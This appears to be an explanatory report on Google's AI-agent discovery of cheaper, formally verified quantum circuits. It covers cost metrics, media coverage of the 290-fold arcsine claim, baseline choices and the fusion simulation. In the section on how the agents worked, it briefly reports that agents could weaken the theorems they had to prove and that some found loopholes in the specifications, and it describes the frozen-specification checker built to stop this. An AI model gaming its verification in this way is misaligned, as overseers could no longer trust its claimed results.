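# Reception and implications of Gemini 4's cheaper quantum algorithms

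## What Google announced and how the cost of a quantum algorithm is counted

On 23 November 2026, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and its quantum computing group, Google Quantum AI, announced that AI agents had found versions of several known quantum algorithms that need fewer computing resources. Teams of agents running on the Gemini 4 model cut the estimated resources for three scientific simulations by a factor of about 12 for one relevant to fusion energy, 8 for one relevant to light-driven chemistry, and 2.5 for one relevant to how the body breaks down medicines. Each new version came with a proof that it works and needs no more resources than claimed, and a computer program checked every step of the proof.

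These savings are theoretical, because no existing quantum computer can run either the old or the new version of any of the three simulations. The "cost" is a count of the resources a future machine would need.

Google announced the work in a blog post, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (2026), by Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush. A much longer paper, *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), by Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, presents the research. The first version was listed on the preprint server arXiv on 6 November, the revised version was posted on 17 November, and the blog post appeared on 23 November. The best gain for parallel search rose from 1.4-fold in the first abstract to 2.57-fold in the revised version, and the fusion gain rose from 11-fold to 12-fold (11.8 before rounding). Some copies contain other values,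 such as 2.55 for search and 10.9 for fusion. The figures below are the later ones.

### Qubits, T gates and spacetime cost

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each 0 or 1, while a quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Engineers build qubits from single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light, and the machines built so far have hundreds to thousands of qubits, according to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026).

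Each such piece of hardware is called a physical qubit, and it makes errors often. The physicist John Preskill (2025) estimated in the slides of a talk that a machine able to run a trillion operations would need error rates about a billion times lower than the current best. That puts today's best rate at around one error per thousand operations, and a computation of a billion steps cannot succeed at that rate.

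Error correction protects the information of one qubit by spreading it over many physical qubits. Engineers repeatedly measure whether groups of these qubits still agree, without reading the stored value. An ordinary computer uses any disagreements to work out where errors have probably occurred, then compensates for them. The protected unit is called a logical qubit, or error-corrected qubit. A machine that can do all this fast enough to run long computations is called a fault-tolerant quantum computer. Error correction takes so much extra hardware that, according to Preskill's slides, a widely useful machine may need millions of physical qubits.

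Programs for a fault-tolerant machine consist of basic operations called gates, some of which need far more resources than others. Clifford gates need almost none, because the control software can track their effects in its records or fold them into measurements the machine has to make anyway. But an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum computer needs at least one other kind. The usual choice is the T gate, which shifts a qubit's phase by 45 degrees.

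The standard error-correcting codes have no direct, low-overhead way to perform a T gate on a logical qubit. Instead, the machine prepares a helper qubit in a special condition called a magic state, cleans it up until it is reliable enough, and uses it up to perform a single T gate. Preparing magic states accounts for most of the overhead of a long computation. If they arrive at a steady rate, the running time is proportional to the number of T gates, so researchers treat that number as the algorithm's length. Many published estimates instead count Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit when two others are both 1. Shirobokov and colleagues count each Toffoli gate as four T gates.

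A resource estimate gives both numbers for a stated problem and accuracy: how many logical qubits the algorithm needs at its peak, and how many T gates it runs through. Google's main measure is the product of the two, the spacetime cost. It works a bit like person-hours. The smallest circuit in the paper, a routine for the arcsine function, uses 100 logical qubits and 3,698 T gates, so its spacetime cost is

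100 × 3,698 = 369,800 ≈ 3.70 × 10⁵.

For the best earlier version, or baseline, the product is at least 1.08 × 10⁸. Dividing this by the new version's figure gives the saving, a factor of about 290. The blog post calls the product "computing cost" and defines it as "a metric that combines required qubits and operations", in a sentence quoted by らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026), a Japanese news item. The metric does not directly measure money or electricity.

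The score multiplies the number of T gates by the number of qubits because an agent could lower either count by increasing the other. It could use fewer T gates by adding qubits to hold lookup tables, or fewer qubits by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them repeatedly.

Still, the product is not the right measure for every machine. Some designs would store idle qubits with little overhead, and Shirobokov and colleagues expect qubits to be scarcer than gates on the first machines. All three scientific simulations need fewer qubits and fewer T gates than their baselines, so the new circuits are better under any weighting of the two, but the size of the improvement depends on the weighting, and a figure like 11.8 applies only to this one. On other designs, which would make many magic states in parallel, running time would depend on how many T gates have to follow one another,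 so the gain can't be worked out from the totals alone.

### How the agents worked

Nobody can test a quantum circuit on thousands of logical qubits by running it, because the hardware doesn't exist and ordinary computers can't simulate it. Earlier AI searches mostly kept to circuits that an ordinary computer could check. Google's researchers replaced the test with a proof. For each problem, they wrote a specification in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a mathematical argument. Each specification defines what the circuit must do and how to count its cost. In the fusion problem, for example, the circuit must reproduce how the particles evolve over time to within an error of 0.01 and return its scratch qubits clean. The specification leaves blanks for the circuit, the number of scratch qubits, the claimed cost and the proofs.

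The researchers then gave teams of agents broad instructions to optimise but no ideas specific to the problem. Each researcher chose a setup, from a single agent to hierarchies in which some agents designed subroutines and others wrote proofs. Agents could use simulations and numerical optimisation to guess what might work, but guesses without proof were not accepted. Because agents that can edit their own files can also weaken the theorem they are supposed to prove, an external checker that they could not alter replayed every submission against a frozen copy of the specification. It accepted a circuit only if the theorems and definitions were unchanged, the proof rested on Lean's standard axioms, and the proved cost matched the claimed one. Some agents also found loopholes in the specifications, which the researchers and teams then closed.

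Teams shared their work through a wiki and an online forum. The wiki held the best verified circuit for each problem, reusable pieces of proof, and notes on dead ends. By default, a new circuit replaced the one on the wiki only if it cut the cost by at least 5%, so that teams didn't waste effort adapting to tiny updates. Every four hours, teams met in the forum, which the researchers call a conference, to propose ideas and criticise each other's claims. Once both channels were running, 61% of the cost reduction came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from the wiki, averaged over the three simulations. The share from other teams ranged from 13% for fusion to 63% for the drug-metabolism problem. These percentages depend on how the researchers classified the origin of each idea, and they concede that credit is often hard to separate. The percentages also don't show how far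 teams would have got in isolation.

Anthropic has also used AI for this kind of work. In October 2026 it reported that its model Claude, given plain-language descriptions of eight quantum circuits and an automated evaluator to score its attempts, had beaten the best published designs, in some cases by a factor of ten or more. Google's project is distinctive because of the proof, which lets a search run on circuits far too large to simulate.

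### The results

The agents worked on five problems. Four have a spacetime cost:

- The arcsine routine is a piece of arithmetic that larger quantum algorithms use to load numbers into quantum states.
- The fusion problem concerns stopping power, the rate at which hydrogen fuel absorbs energy from a fast alpha particle.
- The photochemistry problem follows a molecule of 47 atoms for one femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second.
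- The drug-metabolism problem asks for the lowest energy levels of a short-lived form of cytochrome P450, a type of enzyme that breaks down most medicines.

The fifth, parallel search, has a different unit of cost, so the table gives only the ratios.

| Problem | Baseline cost | New cost | Reduction | New circuit: logical qubits | New circuit: T gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine routine | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | about 290× | 100 | 3,698 |
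| Stopping power (fusion) | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8× | 4,338 | 1.06 × 10¹¹ |
| Molecular dynamics (photochemistry) | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22× | 6,033 | 1.00 × 10¹¹ |
| Cytochrome P450 (drug metabolism) | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49× | 333 | 1.31 × 10⁹ |
| Parallel search, finding any one item | in search rounds | in search rounds | up to 1.22× | – | – |
| Parallel search, finding all items | in search rounds | in search rounds | up to 2.57× | – | – |

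Costs are for a single run. This matters most for fusion, where the full calculation takes 500 runs and the row shows the average cost of one.

The size of a reduction depends on the baseline as much as on the new circuit, and some baselines are harder to beat than others. For photochemistry and cytochrome P450, Shirobokov and colleagues first lowered the published cost by applying improvements from later papers, so their ratios are smaller than a comparison with the original publications would give. The arcsine ratio is so large partly because its baseline is a design from 2018. The fusion and P450 baselines start from papers whose lead authors, Nicholas Rubin and Guang Hao Low, are also on Google's team. The team therefore probably understood those baselines well, but it was also partly measuring itself against its own earlier work.

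Ranking the results by ratio also doesn't show which is closest to practical use. The smallest of the four ratios is for P450, which takes the least computation of the three simulations by a factor of about a thousand.

### Parallel Grover search

Suppose a list of N items contains some marked ones, and the only way to learn whether an item is marked is to query it. To find a marked one, an ordinary computer needs a number of queries proportional to N, while Grover's algorithm, from 1996, needs a number proportional only to the square root of N. In the parallel version, the computer can make m queries at the same time, and algorithms are scored by the expected number of rounds of queries.

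The agents had to handle two tasks: finding any one of k marked items, and finding all k. In both, the algorithm must always return a correct answer, so it can't run faster by accepting a small chance of failure. The researchers scored results on very large lists for all 121 combinations of m and k, where each is a power of two from 1 to 1,024.

Standard Grover search suggests that finding any one marked item should take (π/4) × √(N/mk) rounds. With at least two queries per round and at least two marked items, the best published methods need between 0.942 and 0.997 times that number, while the new circuits need 0.818 times. For a list of 2⁴⁰ items (about a trillion), with 1,024 of them marked and 1,024 queries per round, the formula gives about 804 rounds. The published method takes roughly 802 and the new one roughly 658, which is the 1.22-fold gain. With only one query per round or only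 one marked item, the agents only matched the best known method.

Finding all the items left more room. The new circuits beat the baseline whenever there are at least two marked items, by up to 2.57 times. Some of the gain comes from joining published ideas that earlier papers had used separately, and most of the baselines are single-paper methods, so a patient human might have collected that part. The largest gains come from something new. Earlier methods split the list into m blocks and searched each one, which goes badly because nobody knows how many marked items each block holds. The agents' circuit instead works with a superposition of all possible *sets* of m items:

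1. One round of queries flips the sign of every set that contains an odd number of the marked items still missing.
2. A fixed operation, which requires no knowledge of where the marked items are, then shifts weight towards the sets that contain more of them.
3. After enough repetitions nearly all the weight is on sets that contain every missing item, and one last round of queries records them together.

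This is nice algorithm design, but it doesn't bring any particular machine closer to being built. The number of rounds still grows with the square root of N, as it must for every quantum search, so the gain is a constant factor. The scoring also counts only the queries, while a real computer would have to run the operations between them too.

### Three classes of machine

This report judges how far off a circuit is by comparing its cost with what three projected reference machines could run.

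| Machine | Logical qubits | Length of computation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | about 100 | about 10,000 steps | 10⁶ |
| Medium-term | about 1,000 | about 10⁹ T gates | 10¹² |
| Application-scale | about 10,000 | about 10¹¹ T gates | 10¹⁵ |

The early machine is what Preskill (2025), in *Beyond NISQ*, called a "megaquop" machine, short for a million quantum operations. It would make about one error per million logical gates and could run, for example, a circuit with around 100 logical qubits and 10,000 steps. Preskill uses "mega" loosely, to mean roughly a million. At least one company, QuEra, plans a machine of this class. Its Libra would have over 256 logical qubits and has a target date of 2028, according to *QuEra Announces Libra* (2026).

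Shirobokov and colleagues compiled the other two from published estimates, and the round numbers are midpoints of wide ranges. They put the limits of a medium-term machine at 500 to 2,000 logical qubits and 300 million to 3 billion T gates, and those of an application-scale machine at 5,000 to 20,000 logical qubits and 30 billion to 300 billion T gates. A circuit has to stay within both the qubit limit and the T-gate limit. The fusion circuit needs 4,338 logical qubits, so it would not fit on a medium-term machine even if it needed hardly any T gates.

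The term "application-scale" comes from Preskill, whose slides put such machines at about 10¹² operations. Google's researchers use that size for the medium-term machine and reserve "application-scale" for one a thousand times larger, big enough for the fusion and photochemistry simulations. Two people can therefore agree on when "application-scale" quantum computers will arrive but differ by a factor of a thousand on how many operations those computers could run.

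## Press coverage and the 290-fold saving in one arithmetic routine

The large international news organisations and the quantum computing trade press do not seem to have covered the announcement, but smaller technology sites and one big Chinese portal did. Several of these led with "290 times", which applies only to the arcsine routine, the smallest of the circuits.

### Who led with what

Three articles put the 290-fold figure in their headlines. On 24 November, the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng) published *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), with a headline about computing efficiency rising by up to 290 times. *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper* (Faisal, 2026), published the same day on the Pakistani site Paktechstan, presented the arcsine saving as the main result. Radar Digital, which publishes in Portuguese, Spanish and English, ran *Google uses AI to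 optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) a day later. In Japan, らぼまる put the number in the picture below its headline instead of in the headline itself.

Other outlets put the science first. The Dutch site WATTBA's *AI-agents van Google vinden zuinigere programma's voor toekomstige kwantumcomputers* (2026) ("Google's AI agents find thriftier programs for future quantum computers") opened with nuclear fusion and medicines and mentioned the 290-fold saving only after the scientific results. Fraga's *Agentes de IA da DeepMind encontram ganhos de velocidade quânticos verificados* (2026), for the Brazilian site Google Discovery, focused its headline on the computer-checked proofs and gave the 11.8-fold fusion saving in its summary.

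The outlets that led with 290 also reported limits of the work. 凤凰网 and Radar Digital both passed on Google's caveat that the scientific simulations would probably still need more than the first error-corrected machines can offer, and 凤凰网 printed it in bold. WATTBA made much the same point in its first paragraph. Faisal gave a weaker caveat, that the figures are estimates for future machines and that no existing machine could test circuits of this size. Faisal also reported, as 凤凰网 and Radar Digital did not, that Google's researchers partly constructed the baselines themselves, so outsiders will want to check the comparisons.

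Neither these three nor らぼまる quoted anyone outside Google, so their articles contain no independent judgement of the results.

The headlines' main error was to apply one routine's figure to "quantum algorithms" in general. The resources needed for the three scientific simulations fell only by factors of between 2.5 and 12. A smaller problem is the word "speedup", which came from Google. Its blog post, as らぼまる quotes it, describes "a 290x speedup for arcsin", but the 290 combines savings in qubits and T gates. The number of qubits fell from 245 to 100, a factor of 2.45, and the number of T gates from 440,576 to 3,698, a factor of about 119. If running time follows the number of T gates, as Google assumes in its model, the routine would run about 119 times faster.

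### Why a quantum computer needs arcsines

A qubit in superposition has two numbers, called amplitudes, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. Squaring an amplitude gives the probability of measuring the corresponding value. Many quantum algorithms calculate a number y, store it as a string of bits across several qubits, and then need y as an amplitude.

To make that conversion, the machine rotates a fresh qubit by an angle θ, which gives the value 1 an amplitude of sin θ. For the amplitude to equal y, the angle has to be arcsin(y), the angle whose sine is y. If y is 0.5, the angle is 30 degrees, and a measurement would give 1 with 25% probability.

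An ordinary computer could calculate the angle in advance for a single known y, but the qubits usually hold a superposition of many values of y, each needing its own angle. The quantum circuit therefore has to compute the arcsine of all of them together. Shirobokov and colleagues list uses including loading probability distributions into quantum states, solving systems of linear equations and some methods of random sampling. In such algorithms, the arcsine often accounts for most of the T gates.

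*Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why arithmetic that is trivial on a laptop takes many gates and qubits on a quantum computer. An ordinary program can check whether y is close to 1 and, if it is, switch to a method that works well there. A quantum circuit can't do this because its input may be a superposition of many values, so it runs one fixed sequence of gates that includes the operations for every case. It also can't overwrite or discard intermediate results, because anything left over would stay entangled with the answer and spoil the rest of the computation. Those results take up qubits until the circuit reverses the steps that produced them.

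### The task and the 2018 baseline

In Google's version of the task, y is a 25-bit number, with one bit for the sign, one for the whole part and 23 for the fraction, so neighbouring values differ by 2⁻²³, or about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. The circuit has to add arcsin(y) to a second 25-bit register with an error of at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, which is just over one such step. It has to do this for all 16,777,217 inputs from −1 to 1 and return every scratch qubit to 0. Gu and colleagues point out that designers who accept a small chance of error can sometimes leave out parts of a circuit that only rare inputs need, but Google's specification doesn't allow this.

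Inputs near the ends of the range are difficult because the arcsine curve becomes vertical there. Going from 1 to the next number below it changes the answer by about 2⁻¹¹, or 4,096 times the smallest step. A single polynomial would need a very high degree to follow the curve there. Another approach, CORDIC, builds up the answer by repeated shifts and additions. Shirobokov and colleagues ran the public code for a quantum version of it and found errors of up to 9 × 10⁻³, about 72,000 times the limit.

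Their baseline is a design from *Optimizing Quantum Circuits for Arithmetic*, a 2018 paper by Häner, Roetteler and Svore. For y between −0.5 and 0.5, this design uses a cubic polynomial. Outside that range it turns the problem into one that involves a square root, which it computes by Newton's method, a way of repeatedly improving a guess. The polynomial part takes 138,432 T gates and the square-root part 302,144, including the gates that clean up afterwards. The square-root part also needs more qubits, 245 of them. The baseline cost is therefore

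245 × (138,432 + 302,144) ≈ 1.08 × 10⁸.

This sum probably understates the resources the 2018 design would need for Google's task, because it leaves out the gates that choose between the two parts and combine their results, and the qubits that have to hold values throughout. The 2018 circuit is also less accurate, with an error of about 10⁻⁶, eight times the limit the new circuit had to meet.

On the other hand, the square-root part is out of date. A more recent circuit computes 1/√x, the hard step in finding a square root, with 7,735 Toffoli gates, while the 2018 design spends about 73,000 on the square root. In a footnote, Shirobokov and colleagues estimate that this newer part could shrink the baseline by up to a factor of three, which would reduce the saving from 290-fold to roughly 100-fold. It is a bit odd that they left this baseline as it was in 2018, since they updated two of the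 others. A possible defence is that the combined circuit exists only as an estimate. Still, about 100-fold seems the fairer figure to compare with the other results, and it is a big saving. The Lean proof doesn't settle the question, because it covers the resources the new circuit needs and not the researchers' reading of an old paper.

### From ordinary tests to proof

Unlike with Google's other problems, an ordinary computer can test many of the possible circuits for the arcsine routine, as long as they use only a limited set of gates known as kickmix. In a kickmix circuit, an input that starts as one definite string of bits remains one definite string at every step, apart from a possible change of sign. An ordinary computer can easily follow a single string, so it can check a candidate circuit in seconds.

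The agents started from these circuits and reached one with 102 qubits and 4,884 T gates. The researchers then told them to continue from that circuit in Lean. At first the agents found further improvements that an ordinary computer could still have tested, and then they moved to circuits outside the kickmix set.

| Circuit | Logical qubits | T gates | Spacetime cost | Saving so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
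| 2018 baseline | 245 | 440,576 | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | – |
| Search with ordinary tests | 102 | 4,884 | 498,168 | about 217× |
| Search in Lean, still testable | 100 | 4,152 | 415,200 | about 260× |
| Search in Lean, no longer testable this way | 100 | 3,698 | 369,800 | about 292× |

In their main text, Shirobokov and colleagues shorten this to two stages. They attribute the reduction to 4.15 × 10⁵ to the search with ordinary tests, and a further 11% reduction, to 3.70 × 10⁵, to the search with formal proof. In the fuller account in their appendix, the work in Lean produced a larger reduction of about 26%, from 498,168 to 369,800, but most of the saving still came from ordinary testing.

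The 290-fold saving is therefore a poor example of what is new in the project. Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents had already used this kind of testing to design compact arithmetic circuits, including one for a related function, arcsin(c/x), over a narrower range of inputs. Anthropic's October results also came from such testing. Gu and colleagues report that the search significantly reduced both the qubits and the Toffoli gates in seven of the eight tasks. Human designers seem to have left a lot of room for improvement in quantum arithmetic, and a search can find much of it without formal proof.

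### How the new circuit works

The agents' circuit has no square root. It relies on a table:

1. It sets the sign of y aside and works with the positive value, since arcsin(−y) is just −arcsin(y).
2. It determines which of 440 intervals between 0 and 1 contains that value. The intervals get narrower towards 1, where the curve is steep. The number of leading zeros in 1 − y gives a rough location, and shifting the remaining bits gives the position t within the interval.
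3. It gets three coefficients for that interval, A, B and C, from the table and adds y + A + Bt + Ct² to the output.
4. It clears the scratch qubits by measuring them, which needs no T gates, and then restores y and its sign.

The intervals shrink as the curve steepens, so a simple quadratic is accurate enough on each one. The circuit also saves qubits by reusing them. For example, it adds most of the bits of A to the output and erases them before it has computed all the bits of B and C, so some of the qubits that held A can then hold bits of B or C. At its peak, the circuit needs 50 qubits for the input and output and 50 for scratch work.

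The final 11% came from the table. Each bit of each coefficient depends only on the number of the interval, so the circuit can build it out of AND operations on the bits of that number. In the testable version, each AND uses four T gates. The final version replaces most of the ANDs with 41 small blocks that work by interference. A block puts the qubit for a coefficient bit into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, shifts the phase of one branch relative to the other according to the interval number, and recombines the branches so that the qubit ends up with the right value. The blocks use roughly half as many T gates as the ANDs they replace. The T-gate count for the whole stage that gets the coefficients and adds A falls from 1,348 to 894.

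The recombination leaves an unwanted sign that depends on the interval, and the circuit has to cancel that sign later, which it can do without T gates. More importantly for the search, a qubit in an equal superposition has no definite bit value, so the quick test stops working at that point and the agents had to prove that the circuit was correct.

### The October demonstration

Much of the saving was already public in October. InternetUA's *Від квантових алгоритмів до термоядерного синтезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news item from 15 October based on other outlets' reports, described a demonstration of a model named Gemini 4 Argon. It reported that the model had cut the spacetime cost of an arcsine routine by a factor of more than 100 compared with existing methods, and that scientists had confirmed the result in Lean. Google was promoting Argon by 13 October, when Rao's *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*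 (2026) described using it to control robots.

For the November paper, Shirobokov and colleagues ran their large-scale searches on other models in the same Gemini 4 Carbon family. InternetUA didn't say which existing methods the October figure was measured against. If both figures use the same baseline, the resources the routine needs fell by less than a factor of three between the two announcements. 凤凰网, Faisal and Radar Digital reported the 290-fold saving without mentioning the earlier one.

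### What the saving does for a whole algorithm

Suppose the arcsine routine uses 10% of an algorithm's computing resources. If the whole algorithm uses 100 units, the routine uses 10, and a 290-fold saving reduces those 10 to about 0.03. The other 90 units don't change, so the new total is about 90.03, a reduction by a factor of about 1.11. Even if the routine used no resources at all, the total would only fall to 90.

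In general, if a routine accounts for a share p of the cost and becomes s times cheaper, the whole algorithm becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times cheaper. With s = 290, a routine that takes half the cost gives an overall saving of about 2, and one that takes 90% gives about 9.7. Even at 99%, the overall saving is only about 75-fold, because the remaining 1% now costs more than the arcsines do.

This calculation also slightly overstates the routine's benefit. An algorithm's qubit count is the most qubits it needs at any one time, so saving 145 qubits on the arcsine helps only if the algorithm's qubit use peaks during that step. Otherwise the algorithm gets only the 119-fold saving in T gates.

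Algorithms that use most of their T gates to compute arcsines could still gain a lot. The fusion, photochemistry and drug-metabolism simulations aren't good examples, since the main savings that Shirobokov and colleagues describe for them came from changes to other parts of the circuits.

The arcsine routine is also the only one of the four circuits whose spacetime volume comes close to fitting on an early machine. Running the routine alone would be of little use, since a pocket calculator can find the arcsine of any single number. A machine with 100 logical qubits would have none left for the algorithm that needed the answer.

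## Fusion: how much energy hydrogen fuel takes from an alpha particle

Unlike the arcsine routine, the fusion circuit carries out a complete physics simulation. It follows a fast alpha particle (a helium nucleus) through dense hydrogen as it loses energy to the electrons. Most of the 11.8-fold saving comes from no longer allowing for arrangements of electrons that can't occur in nature.

### Why laser-driven fusion depends on stopping power

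In laser-driven fusion, lasers crush a pellet of deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen, until the nuclei begin to fuse. Each reaction releases a neutron, which mostly escapes, and an alpha particle with an energy of 3.5 million electronvolts. If the alpha particles leave enough of that energy in the fuel to heat it faster than it loses heat, more nuclei fuse and the reaction sustains itself. Physicists call this ignition.

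Stopping power is the energy a particle loses per unit of distance, which equals the average drag on it. It depends on the particle's speed and on the density and temperature of the fuel. On its way to ignition, the fuel passes through a state called warm dense matter, which is too hot for the usual theories of solids and too dense for those of plasmas.

Measurements in this state are rare. *Quantum computation of stopping power for inertial fusion target design* (Rubin, Berry and colleagues, 2023), the source of Google's baseline, explains that only specialised facilities can make warm dense matter, and that the samples are uneven and short-lived. Experimenters must work out the sample's temperature and density while measuring the energy loss. *Experimental discrimination of ion stopping models near the Bragg peak* reports one such measurement in a plasma, at the speeds where the drag is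 greatest and the theories are least certain. The data ruled out several standard models.

### Why ordinary computers can't settle it

Fusion researchers mostly use fast, approximate models of stopping power, because simulating a whole implosion requires values for a huge range of conditions. They check these models against much slower calculations that follow the electrons around many individual atoms. Baczewski (2022), in *Prospects for simulating warm dense matter on a quantum computer*, put the computing time for one graph of stopping powers in warm aluminium at about 250 million processor-hours. The fast models need 10 million to 100 million times less computing time.

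Even the slow calculations are approximate. They use time-dependent density functional theory, which replaces the forces between individual electrons with an average field. With more computing time, researchers can use a finer grid or a larger block of fuel, but the error from the average field remains, and nobody has a rigorous bound on it. Physicists therefore say the method isn't systematically improvable. The error may well be small. Baczewski, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories and a co-author of the baseline paper, notes that the method agrees well with experiments under everyday conditions. But few experiments have tested it in warm dense matter.

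An ordinary computer cannot feasibly do this calculation exactly. In Google's version of the problem, each electron can have any of 250,047 momenta. A full description of 218 electrons would take more than 10⁸⁰⁰ numbers, even after accounting for electrons being identical. A quantum computer could hold the same state, along with the alpha particle, in 3,948 logical qubits.

### The simulated system and its 500 runs

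The simulation contains one alpha particle and 218 electrons moving among 216 fixed protons. They occupy a cube about 0.7 nanometres wide, which repeats in every direction to stand in for a larger piece of fuel. The simulated fuel is about as dense as water. The simulation keeps the protons still because the alpha particle passes too quickly for their motion to matter much.

Each run simulates the motion for between 1 and 10 atomic units of time, and then the machine measures the alpha particle's kinetic energy. An atomic unit is about 24 attoseconds, or 24 billionths of a billionth of a second. The full calculation has 50 runs at each of ten durations, 500 in all. The stopping power is the rate at which the measured energy falls with distance.

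The simulation has to be repeated at each duration because the measured energy varies randomly from run to run and the hot electrons start in a different random arrangement each time. Rubin and colleagues' figure of 500 repetitions is an informed guess based on ordinary simulations, and they left a full test of the effect of the random starting arrangements to later work. They also found that an accuracy target five times looser would need about a tenth as many repetitions.

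### The baseline

The baseline circuit needs 5,650 logical qubits. Dividing its spacetime cost by that number gives the average number of T gates in a run:

5.42 × 10¹⁵ / 5,650 ≈ 9.6 × 10¹¹

The new circuit, with 4,338 qubits, needs only about 1.06 × 10¹¹.

Shirobokov and colleagues recalculated the baseline from the published formula instead of copying a published total. In their 2023 preprint, Rubin and colleagues gave a total of about 2 × 10¹⁷ Toffoli gates for all 500 runs with this method. That total doesn't seem to follow from their inputs, which give about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ when put into the preprint's formula. Google's team used a form of the formula with half as many steps and got 1.2 × 10¹⁴. Against the preprint's total, the saving would have been nearly 20,000-fold, so the recalculation makes the claimed saving much smaller and, as far as the arithmetic shows, much more accurate.

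In another respect, the baseline is easier to beat than those for the other two simulations, because it uses the original study's design without improvements from later papers. An expert who updated that design by hand might have found part of the 11.8-fold saving.

### Walk steps and λ

Both circuits build up the motion by repeating one block of gates, called a walk step, hundreds of thousands or millions of times. The physics enters through H, the mathematical object that contains the energy of each particle's motion and of the attraction or repulsion between each pair. Gates can't apply H directly, because a gate has to keep the total probability at 1 and H doesn't. The circuit therefore splits H into a weighted sum of operations that gates can perform:

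H = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃ + …

The quantity λ (lambda) is the sum of the sizes of the weights:

λ = |w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + …

A walk step puts some scratch qubits into a superposition of all the terms, with each term's share proportional to its weight. It then applies each term's operation to the particles and undoes the superposition. The shares have to add up to 1, so the result is H divided by λ. A larger λ makes H's effect in each step smaller, so simulating a time t takes about λt steps.

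The baseline has a λ of 1,744,784 in atomic units, and the average run lasts 5.5 units, so it takes

1,744,784 × 5.5 ≈ 9.6 million steps.

Each step uses 24,980 Toffoli gates, or 99,920 T gates, which gives the 9.6 × 10¹¹ above. The full formula also has a term that depends on the required accuracy, but at Google's error limit of 0.01 it adds fewer than a thousand steps to a run. Tightening the limit to one in a million would add roughly another thousand. The average-field method lacks this kind of control over the error.

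More than 90% of the baseline's λ comes from forces between pairs of particles. There are 218 × 216 = 47,088 electron-proton pairs and 23,653 electron pairs, and each pair adds 22.53 to λ. The total is so high because λ has to cover every state the qubits could represent, including absurd ones such as all 218 electrons at the same point.

### Moving the electrons to a grid of positions

The baseline stores every electron's momentum and applies all the forces in that form. In each step, the agents' circuit converts the electrons' momenta into positions on a grid, applies the forces on the electrons in that form, and converts back. The conversion is a quantum Fourier transform, a standard routine that does to a quantum state roughly what a spectrum analyser does to a sound. It isn't a new approach, since Rubin and colleagues had already used it in a second method whose computing requirements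 they estimated.

On its own, it doesn't help much either. It halves what each pair adds to λ, from 22.53 to 11.3, but the steps require more computation, which cancels the gain. However, it lets the circuit use a limit on how many electrons can be at each grid point. By the Pauli exclusion principle, two electrons with the same spin can't be in the same place, and electrons have only two possible spins, so no grid point can hold more than two.

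The agents exploited this with a subroutine for short distances. For each grid point near a given proton or electron, it works as follows:

1. The circuit splits into two branches in superposition.
2. It checks all the electrons. Each one that it finds on the grid point multiplies the first branch by i, the square root of −1, and the second branch by −i.
3. The branches recombine, which averages the two results. With n electrons on the point, the average is cos(πn/2).

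The attraction or repulsion should be proportional to n. A value of 1 − n works equally well, because the extra 1 adds the same energy to every state and doesn't affect the motion.

| Electrons on the point (n) | Correct value (1 − n) | Circuit's value (cos(πn/2)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 |

The circuit gives the wrong value when three or more electrons are on one grid point. This is allowed because Google's specification requires the right answer only for states that obey the exclusion principle, and the agents' Lean proof proves that such states never put more than two electrons on one point. Allowing the error keeps the circuit's value between −1 and 1, so each of these terms counts towards λ once, instead of once for every electron that might be on the point.

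Checking every electron takes many gates, so the circuit splits the force into two parts. It checks every electron only for the short-range part, which covers separations below about 0.3 ångströms (0.03 nanometres), where the force is strong. It adds up the weaker long-range part pair by pair. Each pair's long-range part contributes 0.74 to λ, about a thirtieth of what a pair contributed in the baseline. The total λ falls to about 135,600.

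### Keeping a running total of momentum

The protons created a second problem because they don't sit on grid points. To apply the force from a proton, the circuit shifts all the electrons together until the proton lines up with the grid, then shifts them back. The phase change that produces this shift depends on the electrons' total momentum, so the circuit has to add up 218 momenta. Earlier versions did this sum four times in every walk step, which used about a fifth of the step's T gates.

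The final circuit keeps the total in a register of 42 qubits between steps. Each of the three components can range from -6,758 to 6,758, which takes 14 qubits. The stored total stays correct between steps because forces between electrons only pass momentum from one to another, so only the protons and the alpha particle can change it. The circuit clears the register before it applies the forces and rebuilds it afterwards, which halves the number of sums and cuts the T gates per step by 10%.

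The agents also found a lot of waste in the scratch space. The baseline has 1,702 scratch qubits and the new circuit has 390, including the 42 for momentum. In one exchange, teams narrowed a shared scratch register from 288 qubits to 231 over five successive wiki entries, and later to 210.

### How the savings combine

| | Baseline | New circuit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk steps per run | 9.60 million | 747,000 | 12.8× fewer |
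| T gates per step | 99,920 | about 141,500 | 1.42× more |
| T gates per run | 9.59 × 10¹¹ | 1.06 × 10¹¹ | 9.1× fewer |
| Logical qubits | 5,650 | 4,338 | 1.30× fewer |

The new circuit takes 12.8 times fewer steps, but each step uses 1.42 times as many T gates, so the total number of T gates falls by a factor of 12.8 / 1.42 ≈ 9. The circuit also needs 1.30 times fewer qubits, so the product of T gates and qubits falls by a factor of about 11.7, or 11.8 from unrounded figures.

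Rubin and colleagues had found that swapping each electron's data in and out of a working register took more computation than any other part of their walk step. They thought further improvement was unlikely with their way of representing the problem. The agents changed the representation, which made each step take more computation but meant that far fewer steps were needed.

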